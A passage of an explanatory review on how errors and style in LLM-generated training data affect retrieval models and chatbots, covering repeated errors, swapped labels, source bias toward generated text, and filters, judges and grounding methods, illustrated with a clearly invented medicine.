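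Other errors recur every time a model answers the same question. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 more answers to each question that a model had answered wrongly. They called an error self-consistent if all the answers had the same meaning. Larger models made far fewer varying errors than smaller models, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. A larger generator may therefore repeat a greater share of its errors. In synthetic data, the prompts also vary, which should prevent some of this repetition.

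The causes of these errors are unknown, but Tan and colleagues suggest that common misconceptions in the training data may be one of them. Some of the mistakes in earlier examples would probably recur for other reasons. If a leaflet misprints a dose, a generator will copy the wrong dose into every text it writes from that leaflet. If a prompt names a persona's home town, the generator can mention the town in many queries where it doesn't belong.

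Reasoning before answering can also make errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, two wrong answers to the same problem matched 38% of the time without reasoning and 51% with it. The match rate rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five benchmarks. Reasoning also made wrong answers rarer, so a generator that reasons may still produce fewer repeated errors. Althoubi tested only maths and multiple-choice questions, so the result may not hold for long documents.

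Using several generators might make some of the repeated errors less consistent. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues used this difference to detect errors but didn't test whether mixing generators produces better training data.

Model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, is a different process, in which models lose variety because each generation trains on text from the one before. Rare content disappears first. If a fact appears in one of every 1,000 texts, a random sample of 1,000 texts has a 37% chance of not including it, and a model trained only on that sample can't reproduce it for the next generation. This can happen even if every text is true, whereas a model can learn a planted falsehood in a single round of training.

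## Experiments on what retrieval models learn from generated text

A retrieval model ranks documents and does not generate text, so a false sentence in its training data matters only if it changes how the model ranks them.

Suppose a generated positive document for the query "when was Tarvexil approved" gives 2013, and the right year is 2011. The document is still about Tarvexil's approval, so training moves the query towards texts on that subject, including the accurate ones. The year is a tiny part of the text. The model would probably find an accurate page about as well as it would have otherwise. That is an argument, not a measurement, and it fails in at least three situations:

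- The positive document and the hard negative differ only in the false detail. For *Modular Expert Merging for Biomedical Retrieval* (2026), researchers had GPT-5 write negatives that keep the topic and wording but are irrelevant or contradictory. If the positive document is the one with the error, training rewards the error.
- The label is wrong.
- Generated text has a recognisable style, and the model learns the style instead of the meaning.

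### The cost of a swapped label

With one negative, the contrastive loss depends only on the difference between two cosine similarities. If a relevant document scores 0.70 and an irrelevant one scores 0.65, dividing by a temperature of 0.02 gives 35 and 32.5, a difference of 2.5.

| | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | log(1 + e^−2.5) ≈ 0.08 | log(1 + e^2.5) ≈ 2.58 |
| Share p of the document labelled positive | 0.92 | 0.08 |
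| Strength of the push, (1 − p) / 0.02 | 3.8 | 46 |

The last row is the rate at which the loss changes with the similarity of the document labelled positive, and it determines how strongly the example changes the model. When the labels are correct, the model already ranks the pair properly, so the example has little effect. Swapping the labels makes the effect about 12 times as large, and training then moves the irrelevant document towards the query and the relevant one away. If 7.6% of such pairs had swapped labels and the model couldn't distinguish them from the rest, the opposing effects would cancel at this gap of 0.05, and more training wouldn't widen it.

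Most real mistakes are milder than a full swap, and usually the positive document is fine but one of the negatives is also relevant. Thakur and colleagues raised a small model's BEIR score from 50.8 to 51.5 by relabelling. They also tried two simpler fixes. Dropping only the wrong negatives raised the score to 51.1, and deleting every affected example lowered it to 50.6. On the seven test datasets unrelated to the training data, relabelling raised the average from 42.5 to 44.5.

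These gains are modest, given that about two thirds of the MS MARCO examples had at least one wrong negative. One reason may be that over three quarters of these examples had only one or two wrong negatives, usually out of about 25.

None of the studies discussed here deliberately swapped labels in synthetic data and retrained the model. The closest experiment is Paull's, which removed wrong negatives from synthetic pairs and had mixed results.

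### When style gives the answer away

*When Hard Negatives Hurt* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of combining human-written positives with model-written negatives, as in part of Shao and colleagues' data. The team, which is different from the Qwen3 developers, trained a 600-million-parameter model on real queries and positives and varied the negatives. The scores are nDCG@10.

| Negatives for each query | Average of four datasets | TriviaQA |
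|---|---|---|
| 15 random documents | 62.81 | 53.56 |
| 15 found by word matching | 64.65 | 56.75 |
| Generated only | 1.71 | 0.00 |
| 15 found and 3 generated | 63.05 | 53.16 |
| 15 found and 3 generated, with the team's remedies | 66.55 | 59.02 |

A score of zero is worse than bad training data alone would explain. The likely reason is that, when every negative is generated, the model can reach a very low loss by distinguishing human text from generated text, without using the query. That ability doesn't help it search a collection in which all the documents are human-written.

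In the mixed training, the generated negatives' weight in the loss fell more than a thousandfold as the model learned to identify them. Their gradients were still sizeable but reflected relevance less and less.

Other studies of mixing found different results. *SyNeg* (2024) introduced the mixture that Zhang and colleagues retested, and reported better retrieval with it. In *Don't Retrieve, Generate* (2025), generated negatives led to lower BEIR scores than negatives from the collection, and combining the two sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

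The remedy changes both the negatives and the training loss. A generator lists the requirements that the positive document meets, then writes a negative that breaks exactly one of them, using documents from the collection as style examples. During training, an extra loss term spreads out the generated negatives' similarity scores so that a document's source can no longer be inferred from its score. On TriviaQA, the new negatives alone raised the score from 56.75 to 57.61, and the loss term with the old negatives raised it from 56.75 to 57.11.

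One suggested way to break a requirement is to change the date of events from 2019 to 2017, so this remedy can add deliberately false documents to the dataset.

### A preference for generated text

When the positives are generated as well, a model could instead learn to favour generated text. Many retrieval models do so even without such training. In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had Llama 2 and ChatGPT rewrite human passages without changing the meaning. They put both versions in one collection and found that neural retrieval models tended to rank the rewrites higher, which they called source bias. Word-matching methods have no such consistent preference, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025).

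Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, measured the preference for 13 retrieval models on 14 datasets, mostly with Llama 2 rewrites. They looked at the first five results for each query and gave position i a weight of 1 / log₂(1 + i), so that the top result counts most. Their measure is

ΔNDSR@5 = human passages' share of the weight − generated passages' share.

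A score of −0.10 means that generated passages hold 55% of the weight and human ones 45%.

Five of the models had been trained mainly on queries with labelled relevant passages, as in MS MARCO. All five favoured generated text on all 14 datasets, with averages between −0.10 and −0.12. General-purpose embedding models varied. GTE favoured generated text on 13 datasets, while BCE favoured human text on 12. Results were also mixed for models trained without relevance labels.

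To test whether the labelled data caused this, the team took three models trained without labels and trained them further on MS MARCO. The table gives their mean scores over the 14 datasets.

| Model | Before | After MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +0.02 | −0.07 |
| E5, unsupervised | −0.02 | −0.11 |
| SimCSE | +0.17 | −0.09 |

Huang and colleagues call the shift consistent, but in 8 of the 42 combinations of model and dataset, the model moved towards human text. In all 8, the model had initially favoured generated text. The averages are still convincing, and three runs with different random seeds gave similar results.

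MS MARCO dates from 2016 and contains human-written passages, so a retrieval model trained on it can learn to prefer generated text without seeing any. The proposed explanation is that relevant passages in MS MARCO are more polished than the rest of the collection, and that language models polish text in a similar way when they rewrite it. In the models' embeddings, the average step from an irrelevant to a relevant passage points in roughly the same direction as the step from a human passage to its rewrite.

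### The dispute over perplexity

Dai and colleagues had suggested that generated text is easier for these models to process, partly because it has lower perplexity, meaning that its words are more predictable to a language model. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argued in *Perplexity-Trap* that low perplexity causes the higher scores. They rewrote the same passages with different amounts of randomness and found that average perplexity correlated with one retrieval model's average scores more strongly than −0.8. They also estimated the causal effect statistically, but their estimate assumes that being generated affects a passage's score only through perplexity, which is the point in dispute.

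Later measurements on individual passages don't support a large role for perplexity. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) computed perplexity with the retrieval model's own encoder. If perplexity had a large effect, the version with lower perplexity should usually have scored higher, but it did so only about half the time, and in just 42% of pairs for Contriever on one dataset. Huang and colleagues found correlations of −0.02 to −0.03 between perplexity and score over 57.6 million query-document pairs, so perplexity accounts for at most about 0.1% of the variation in score.

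Length doesn't fully explain the preference for generated text either. The rewrites were usually shorter than the originals, so Huang and colleagues made longer ones. The models trained on relevance labels then favoured generated text less strongly, but still favoured it on most datasets.

### Training on rewritten passages

Xion and Nejdl also ran the experiment closest to the question here. They trained four models on human passages and, separately, on Llama 2 rewrites of the same passages, and then searched a collection containing both versions. They scored the preference as

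(H − G) / (H + G) × 100,

where H and G are the nDCG scores when only the human or only the generated version counts as relevant. The table uses the top result alone. Positive numbers mean a preference for human text.

| Model | SciFact: trained on human text | SciFact: trained on rewrites | NQ320K: trained on human text | NQ320K: trained on rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | −10.0 | −16.7 | +43.7 | −5.7 |
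| Contriever | −16.5 | −57.1 | +96.4 | −49.7 |
| AugTriever, TQGen+ version | +17.1 | −24.5 | +46.4 | +16.1 |
| AugTriever, All version | −10.2 | −54.8 | +32.6 | −3.6 |

Training on rewrites moved the preference towards generated text in all eight comparisons. The figures look large partly because they count only the top result, so the version ranked first gets all the credit and the other gets none. Over the first five results, Contriever's figure shrinks from −49.7 to −15.0.

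Huang and colleagues' explanation may not apply to this result. Xion and Nejdl mention no hard negatives, so their negatives were probably other passages from the same source. If so, the models couldn't have told positives from negatives by whether a passage was generated. They may instead give higher scores to text that resembles their training documents.

This is good evidence that the style of generated training documents can affect rankings. It is weaker evidence about invented documents, because the generated documents were an older model's rewrites of real passages, paired with real queries. Both versions were meant to say the same thing, so the preference is for text from a particular source rather than for false content.

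### Two ways to reduce the preference

Huang and colleagues first used only negatives that were relevant passages for other queries. This made the positive and negative passages equally polished, and the average preference was only −0.023. Adding one hard negative per query from the wider collection moved the average to −0.097. The less biased model was slightly worse at search, with an nDCG@5 of 47.5 against 49.3.

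Their other remedy needs no retraining. They averaged the difference between the embeddings of rewrites and originals over 1,100 pairs from other datasets, and scaled it to a vector n of length 1. They then removed that direction from each passage's embedding v:

v′ = v − (v · n) n.

Depending on the model, the projection left between 13% and 68% of the average preference for generated text. It also reduced the preference in 23 of 25 cases on rewrites by the newer Qwen3-32B. On five datasets it left 51% of the preference on average, compared with 65% for the correction proposed in *Perplexity-Trap*. Search scores are reported for the change of negatives but not for the projection, so the projection's effect on search quality is unclear.

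### True and false passages side by side

*Fact or Facsimile?* (Wu, Zeng and Ding, 2025) tested whether retrieval models rank a true passage above false ones. Each query was the start of a text, and the candidates were one true continuation and three copies with a small factual change, such as "Wireless Bill" in place of "Telegraph Bill". The models typically chose the true continuation 25% to 35% of the time, and guessing would give 25%.

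Wu and colleagues tested models including Microsoft's e5-mistral-7b-instruct, ReasonIR-8B and a KaLM-Embedding model, which come from projects that trained on invented documents. They didn't compare versions with and without that training, so the models' scores can't be attributed to it.

The language models that the retrieval models were built on scored 60% to 70% on the same questions, and Wu and colleagues conclude that training for retrieval reduces factual knowledge. But they scored the language models by how probable each sentence was and the retrieval models by cosine similarity, so some of the gap may come from the different scoring methods.

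The best retrieval model scored 33.3% when choosing among four versions of a sentence, and 26.6% when 996 sentences from other questions were added. The additions lowered its score by only about 7 points, though Wu and colleagues present this as a serious decline. The small drop shows that the model was good at finding the right topic, but its choice among the four versions was nearly at chance.

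Wording affected the models' results more than truth did. When GPT-4.1 reworded the true sentences to look as unlike the query as possible, accuracy fell to about 30% on questions the models had previously answered correctly. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) describes related biases, such as favouring short passages and literal matches, which can lead retrievers to rank such passages above ones that contain the evidence.

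Retrieval models are somewhat sensitive to facts, though. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) compares one-sentence passages that are identical except for the answer, which is either the recorded one or an alternative of the same type. It also measures how strongly each retrieval model predicted the recorded answer, by attaching the word-prediction part of the original language model to it.

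In all eight models, a stronger expectation of an answer correlated with a bigger lead for the passage containing it, with correlations from 0.21 to 0.52. The correlations remained positive, from 0.13 to 0.30, when that passage was about a different relation from the one in the query. For a query about George Washington's siblings, such a passage could name a sibling but say something else about them.

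These results are more consistent than they seem. Avigad and colleagues used only cases in which the model already favoured the recorded answer, and the answer made up much of each short sentence. They found a preference for familiar answers, which helps when the familiar answer is true and hurts when the facts have changed. On questions with several correct answers, the models still favoured the familiar ones.

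A model whose training data never mentioned Tarvexil should have no such preference between 40 mg and 80 mg. If it were then trained on thousands of generated positives that gave the limit as 80 mg, it might rank pages with that number higher. A repeated false claim could affect search this way, but Avigad and colleagues tested models that were already trained and didn't train any on false claims.

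### When a chatbot reads the results

A chatbot that looks things up reads the documents in the collection, not the retrieval model's training data, so a false sentence in a training triple can reach a user only indirectly. The route has four steps, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Training on generated documents makes the retrieval model favour generated text | Shown for rewritten passages |
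| The collection contains generated pages with false claims | Depends on the collection |
| The false page ranks as high as an accurate one | Shown for single sentences with small changes |
| The chatbot repeats the claim | Shown in attacks with planted passages, which Wu and colleagues cite |

None of these studies followed the whole route to a chatbot's answer with a retrieval model trained on synthetic data. The answer also depends on what else the chatbot receives. If it receives both the Tarvexil leaflet and the page with the false 80 mg limit, it may detect the conflict, but it can't if only the false page is near the top of the search results.

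Chatbots may also weigh sources differently from retrieval models. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* found that three language models, when told who had written each source, could favour those labelled as human-written, though most web pages have no such label.

Xion and Nejdl warn of a feedback loop in which retrieval models favour generated pages, developers train new models on those pages, and the preference grows. Huang and colleagues cite similar concerns, but neither team tested for such a loop.

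### When the documents train a text-writing model

Reusing the same documents to train a chatbot removes most of the protection that ranking offers. A chatbot learns to predict the words in the documents, including the wrong year in a positive document, even though that error did not harm search. If the developer drops the labels, the chatbot also learns from the hard negatives, including contradictory medical passages like those GPT-5 wrote.

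The experiments on planted facts suggest that a chatbot trained on retrieval triples would rarely learn a single stray error firmly, but could if the error were repeated across thousands of triples. None of these studies trained a chatbot on such triples, so this is a prediction from other kinds of data.

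## Tests of grounding, filtering and fact-checking

Developers can keep bad examples out of training by giving the generator a source to write from, or by checking the finished examples and dropping or correcting the faulty ones. Most published checks are designed to improve search scores, so they test relevance much more often than truth.

### Similarity filters

A similarity filter computes the embeddings of a query and its positive document, and drops the pair if their cosine similarity is below a threshold. This takes little compute because it needs no further text generation. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at 0.7 for Qwen3 Embedding. They don't report what share of pairs the filter dropped, or how training on unfiltered pairs would have compared.

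The invented medicine Tarvexil, which has a limit of 40 mg a day, illustrates what such a filter misses. The query is "Tarvexil maximum daily dose", and the similarities are made up.

| Document | Similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The leaflet's paragraph with the 40 mg limit | 0.86 | Kept |
| The same paragraph with the limit changed to 80 mg | 0.85 | Kept |
| A nurse's forum reply: "two of the 20s, then stop until tomorrow" | 0.62 | Dropped |
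| A soup recipe | 0.10 | Dropped |

The false page passes because it is about the right subject. Real retrieval models behave similarly. In Wu and colleagues' test, the models picked a true sentence over three slightly altered copies little more often than chance. The filter can catch a positive document on the wrong topic or a query that has drifted off subject. It will probably miss a query in which "under £8,000" has become "over £8,000", because most of the words are the same.

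### Round-trip filters

A round-trip filter keeps a generated query only if a retrieval model can use it to find the source document again. *Promptagator* (2022) does this without any outside data:

1. The generator writes queries for the documents.
2. The developers train a first retrieval model on all the pairs, good and bad.
3. This model searches the collection with each query.
4. The query stays in the training set only if its source document is among the top K results.

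Filtering data with a model trained on the same data probably works because the good pairs teach the model a consistent rule and scattered mistakes don't. If so, the filter should be worse at catching mistakes that follow a pattern, such as asking about children's doses whenever a leaflet is matched with a paediatric nurse.

Gwon and colleagues list Promptagator's nDCG@10 on seven datasets with and without the filter. They took the unfiltered scores from a chart, so very small differences are not meaningful.

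| Dataset | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| DBPedia | 33.2 | 38.0 |
| HotpotQA | 57.6 | 61.4 |
| SCIDOCS | 17.1 | 18.4 |
| ArguAna | 58.2 | 59.4 |
| FiQA | 46.3 | 46.2 |
| NFCorpus | 34.1 | 33.4 |
| SciFact | 66.4 | 65.0 |
| Average | 44.7 | 46.0 |

DBPedia and HotpotQA account for nearly all of the average gain. Promptagator had far more documents for these two than Gwon and colleagues used, so it could lose queries without much harm. NFCorpus and SciFact are small collections, where the filter may have removed examples needed for training.

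The filter can't distinguish a bad query from a good one that is too hard for the first model. "Is three Tarvexil since breakfast too many?" is a good query because the leaflet can be used to answer it: three 20 mg tablets exceed the limit. But the leaflet doesn't mention three tablets or breakfast, so a weak model might rank it low. "How much Tarvexil can I safely give a child in one day?" shares more words with the leaflet, which covers only adults. The filter could therefore drop the good query and keep the bad one.

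In *Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data* (2020), round-trip filtering raised the share of exactly correct answers by 7.2 points when a model had written both the questions and the answers. But when the answers came from people, the filter discarded questions with good answers, and losing this data significantly hurt the weaker of two models. Writing two questions per answer and filtering each separately gained about a point.

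Some developers exclude hard queries on purpose. *S³-R1* (2026) describes training data for a search agent, a model that runs several searches before it answers. The developers drop any question that the generator can't answer from the first 40 documents that word matching finds. The agent uses the same word-matching tool and sees at most 25 documents, so it would learn little from questions that the tool can't handle. The same filter would suit an embedding-based retrieval model badly, because that kind of model is meant to handle those questions.

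*Entity-Conditioned Question Generation for Robust Attention Distribution in Neural Information Retrieval* (2022) takes the opposite approach to round-trip filtering. A separate reading model must first find an answer to the query in the passage with high confidence. Of these pairs, the researchers keep only those that their current retrieval model scores low, because it has the most to learn from them. This method checks a query's validity separately from its difficulty, while a round-trip filter measures both together.

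Developers can also correct labels instead of dropping queries. In *Noisy Self-Training with Synthetic Queries for Dense Retrieval* (2023), a teacher model either filtered the synthetic pairs or supplied new labels for them. Both methods worked well, but relabelling was better.

### Model judges

A language model can judge whether a document answers a query, or whether a text is faithful to its source. *It's All Relative!* (2023) generated both relevant and irrelevant queries for each document. It then gave each query back to the language model, along with the document and some labelled examples, and kept the query only if the model predicted the intended label.

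Studies usually report how often such judges agree with people. These figures are easier to interpret next to the agreement a judge would get by always giving the more common answer. The first two rows come from the checks on SYNTRA's labels and on the car queries. The others come from *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, which tested several checkers on about 3,000 human-labelled claims about 100 people.

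| Judgment | Judge | Agreement with people | Always the common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the document relevant to the query? | SYNTRA's labelling model | 91% | 80% |
| Is the car query faithful to the request? | Three models, by majority | 83% | 75% |
| Does the reference support the claim? | MiniCheck | 83% | 57% |
| Does the reference support the claim? | GPT-4o | 84% | 57% |
| Does the reference support the claim? | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75% | 57% |

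The car judges and MiniCheck both reached 83%, but that was only 8 points better than accepting everything for the car judges, compared with 26 points for MiniCheck. MiniCheck, a small model built for this one task, nearly matched GPT-4o at much lower cost. The car judges' mistakes were almost all false alarms, which matter less when a developer can cheaply generate replacements.

Developers can also repeat the judgments. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), a model checks its own answers in three ways. It infers the question from the answer and compares that guess with the real question, looks for factual, arithmetic and logical errors, and judges whether the answer is complete and correct. The developers repeat each check a set number of times and reject the answer if it fails once. With three repetitions, an answer must pass nine judgments. If each judgment wrongly rejected 5% of good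 answers, independently of the others, about 63% of good answers would survive.

Repeating a check helps catch careless mistakes, but it does little against false information the model has learned. If the generator has wrongly learned that Tarvexil's limit is 80 mg, the same model acting as judge will probably accept that figure every time. GEM's recipe carries this risk because Shen and Macdonald used one model both to write the query analyses and to filter them. The filter accepted the analysis that wrongly called Lake Eufaula a natural lake.

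A judge from another model family might catch more of these errors. Tan and colleagues found that a Llama model shared fewer than a tenth of a Qwen model's consistent errors, though they tested short answers, not the filtering of training data. Giving the judge a source would probably help more, because the judge then only has to compare two texts and relies less on its memory.

### Grounded generation: SYNTH

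The most detailed evidence on grounded generation comes from SYNTH, a corpus of nearly 80 billion tokens in eight languages. It trains models that write text, not retrieval models. *It's All Training* describes how the developers tied each question-and-answer item to a Wikipedia passage:

1. They chose 58,698 articles, of which Wikipedia's editors list 50,000 as vital. The rest cover law, medicine and chemistry. They split the 10,000 most important articles into sections and used only the introductions of the other vital ones.
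2. A model with 12 billion parameters, which they had trained for this task, writes queries for each passage. A program randomly sets the type of query, its complexity, the language and the kind of user, such as an expert or an informal reader.
3. A search by embeddings finds the most similar other passage in the collection.
4. A second trained model receives the query and both passages, and writes a line of reasoning and an answer.

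The published pipeline has no later step that compares the answer with the passages. The developers measured the accuracy of models trained on SYNTH but not of the corpus itself, so the corpus's error rate is unknown.

Each model was asked about 500 subjects drawn at random from SYNTH's Wikipedia articles, and each reply was checked claim by claim against the subject's article. Precision leaves out open claims, which the article neither supports nor contradicts, while the macro score counts them against the model. The models Monad and Baguettotron were trained only on SYNTH.

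| Model | Training tokens | Contradicted claims | Precision | Macro score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monad (56M) | 180 billion | 21.7% | 42.9% | 16.3% |
| OPT-350M | 180 billion | 22.5% | 17.2% | 6.6% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 2 trillion | 13.6% | 57.6% | 19.4% |
| LFM2.5-350M | 28 trillion | 15.1% | 59.3% | 22.0% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 4 trillion | 16.0% | 61.8% | 26.6% |
| Baguettotron-350M | 200 billion | 17.3% | 65.1% | 32.4% |
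| Qwen3-0.6B | 36 trillion | 16.3% | 65.7% | 31.6% |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 5 trillion | 8.0% | 77.4% | 29.5% |
| Baguettotron-600M | 158 billion | 11.0% | 79.3% | 41.7% |
| OLMoE (7B) | 5.1 trillion | 7.0% | 82.6% | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-MoE (16B) | 2 trillion | 7.6% | 82.9% | 38.3% |
| Baguettotron-MoE (13B) | 50 billion | 10.3% | 81.7% | 46.3% |

The SYNTH models did very well for the amount of text they trained on. Baguettotron-MoE had the highest macro score, though it trained on only a fortieth as many tokens as DeepSeek-MoE. But its precision was slightly lower than that of OLMoE and DeepSeek-MoE, a difference within the margin of error, and a larger share of its claims contradicted the article. The developers therefore overstate the results when they write that their models lead on both measures in every size group.

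Its lead on the macro score comes from having fewer open claims, 44% against 60% for OLMoE and 56% for DeepSeek-MoE. The test favours it on this measure because the SYNTH models learned about each subject from the same article that served as the reference. A true fact that OLMoE had learned elsewhere on the web would count as open.

Baguettotron-MoE usually declined to answer questions about subjects outside the corpus. When it did answer, its precision was only 62%, compared with 82% on subjects in the corpus. OLMoE's precision stayed at about 81%. Grounding therefore seems to have taught Baguettotron-MoE the chosen articles and some caution about other subjects, but it didn't make the model's claims about those subjects reliable.

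The developers also trained the same 600-million-parameter design on plain English Wikipedia text, then gave it some chat training. This model answered 10.2% of open-ended benchmark questions correctly, compared with 24.3% for the SYNTH version. This suggests that rewriting a source as questions and answers teaches a small model more than repeating the source does. To test grounding itself, the developers would have needed a second corpus in which the same generator answered the same questions without the passages.

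In a smaller experiment, the developers generated about 460 million tokens from telecommunications standards and related Wikipedia articles, then trained the 600-million-parameter model further on those tokens. The share of its claims about the standards that were supported rose sharply, from 21.5% to 38.8%, but most were still unsupported.

### What a real source can't fix

The source may be wrong or out of date. SYNTH's developers added 130 documents partly to cover events and AI research more recent than their copy of Wikipedia. Answers generated from any other article that has changed since then will still be outdated. If Tarvexil's manufacturer lowered the limit to 30 mg next year, a text that matched the old leaflet would become dangerous.

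The generator can also add claims while it rewrites. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, a model had to merge a list of checked claims into a paragraph without adding anything. The reference supported 94.4% of the claims in one set of finished biographies and 92.7% in another. The researchers examined 20 of the faulty cases and found that the merging step had invented something in 5. Most of the other faults came from other steps, so merging adds errors only occasionally. SYNTH's generator has a much freer task, and its second passage may lead it to invent a connection between two subjects.

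Single claims are easier to control. For *SynClaimEval* (2025), a generator wrote claims that a long document supports, contradicts or leaves open. Three annotators agreed with the intended label for 97% to 99% of the claims in each group. So a generator can follow a source closely when each output is short and has one narrow purpose.

For retrieval training, a real source protects only the document, not the query that the generator writes for it.

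### Checking claims against evidence

Checking each claim against retrieved evidence is the most direct test of truth. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, applied it to training data for chatbots, using 3,468 prompts with human-written answers. They kept the human answer if a prompt needed no factual knowledge, such as a request to summarise a text. For the other prompts, their method, Evidence Rewrite, works as follows:

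1. The model that they plan to train, Qwen3-4B, drafts an answer and then expands it.
2. GPT-4o-mini splits the answer into claims.
3. A search finds five Wikipedia pages for each claim and picks the five most relevant extracts.
4. GPT-4o-mini labels the claim as supported or not supported by these extracts.
5. GPT-4o-mini writes a new answer from the supported claims, or a refusal if too little is left.

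After training, each model described 500 varied subjects, about half of which had no Wikipedia page, and 500 people who each had a Wikipedia page. The table shows the share of each model's claims that the evidence supported, excluding refusals and claims that the evidence could neither confirm nor refute.

| Training answers | Varied subjects | People | Supported claims about people |
|---|---|---|---|
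| Human-written | 76.6% | 36.0% | 5,061 |
| The model's own, unchecked | 73.0% | 34.0% | 5,066 |
| The model's own, checked against Wikipedia | 80.1% | 42.3% | 3,663 |
| Human-written, cut to what the model can recall | 84.2% | 56.2% | 2,561 |

Checking raised accuracy by 7 to 8 points over unchecked answers, but the model gave 28% fewer supported claims about people. The checked answers also went through the expansion and rewriting steps, so these differences may not come from checking alone. Without the expansion, the accuracy gain was about 6 points on varied subjects and 4 on people.

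Recall Rewrite, shown in the last row, tests whether the model can reproduce each claim when asked about it in different ways, and removes the claims it can't. It doesn't look anything up. This method produced the most accurate model, but that model refused to describe 252 of the 500 people. The result agrees with earlier experiments in which it mattered more that training claims were familiar than that they were verified. Recall Rewrite would be a poor way to clean documents that other developers will reuse, though, because a model can consistently recall a common misconception.

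The $43.98 cost that Becker and colleagues report is for Recall Rewrite. It works out to about 1.3 cents per example, or about $6,300 for 500,000 examples of similar length. Evidence Rewrite needs one comparison per claim instead of ten, but it also needs a search for every claim. Becker and colleagues consider Recall Rewrite too expensive for large collections of training data, and long documents would raise the cost further.

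A checker's accuracy limits what filtering can achieve. If 100 of 2,000 claims are false, a checker that is right 83% of the time about both true and false claims removes 83 of the false claims and 323 of the true ones. The 83% figure matches MiniCheck's overall accuracy, though its errors may not divide so evenly. Filtering lowers the false share from 5% to about 1%, but about four out of five discarded claims are true. For obscure subjects, the checker may discard more true claims because the evidence is harder to find.

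*EG-GRPO* (2026) trained search agents on synthetic questions that came with evidence claims. It required each claim to be concrete, relevant to the question and verifiable from public web pages, and removed examples with ambiguous or unverifiable claims. The same rule would remove all the content from many invented documents, such as the generated legal briefs about a faulty product that never existed.

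### Fictional labels and invented names

A developer could leave false content in the data and mark it as fiction. In the closest test of this approach, Slocum and colleagues added notices that described each document as false, but the notices hardly weakened the model's belief in plausible claims.

Replacing real names with invented ones should also limit the damage, because a false dose for the invented medicine Tarvexil can't mislead anyone about a real one. This argument is untested, and general errors, such as a wrong boiling point for water, would remain. Training on many texts about invented names might make models more likely to call made-up things real, as happened when Sutradhar and Roger trained models on documents about a single false fact. Invented names wouldn't suit a search engine for real medicines, which has to learn their real names.

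The table below combines the test results with what follows from how each safeguard works.

| Safeguard | False claim | Unsupported claim | Unfaithful query | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity filter | No | No | Only a change of topic | Only off-topic positives |
| Round-trip filter | No | No | Some, along with hard valid queries | Some wrong positives |
| Relevance judge | Rarely | No | Rarely | Most |
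| Faithfulness judge with the source or request | Only if the source contradicts it | Many | Most, with false alarms | No |
| Grounded generation | Fewer, if the source is right | Fewer | No | No |
| Claim check against outside evidence | Many, if evidence exists | Only if the evidence also lacks it | No | No |
| Fictional label | Little effect on plausible claims | Untested | No | No |
| Invented names | Less harm to real subjects, in theory | No | No | No |
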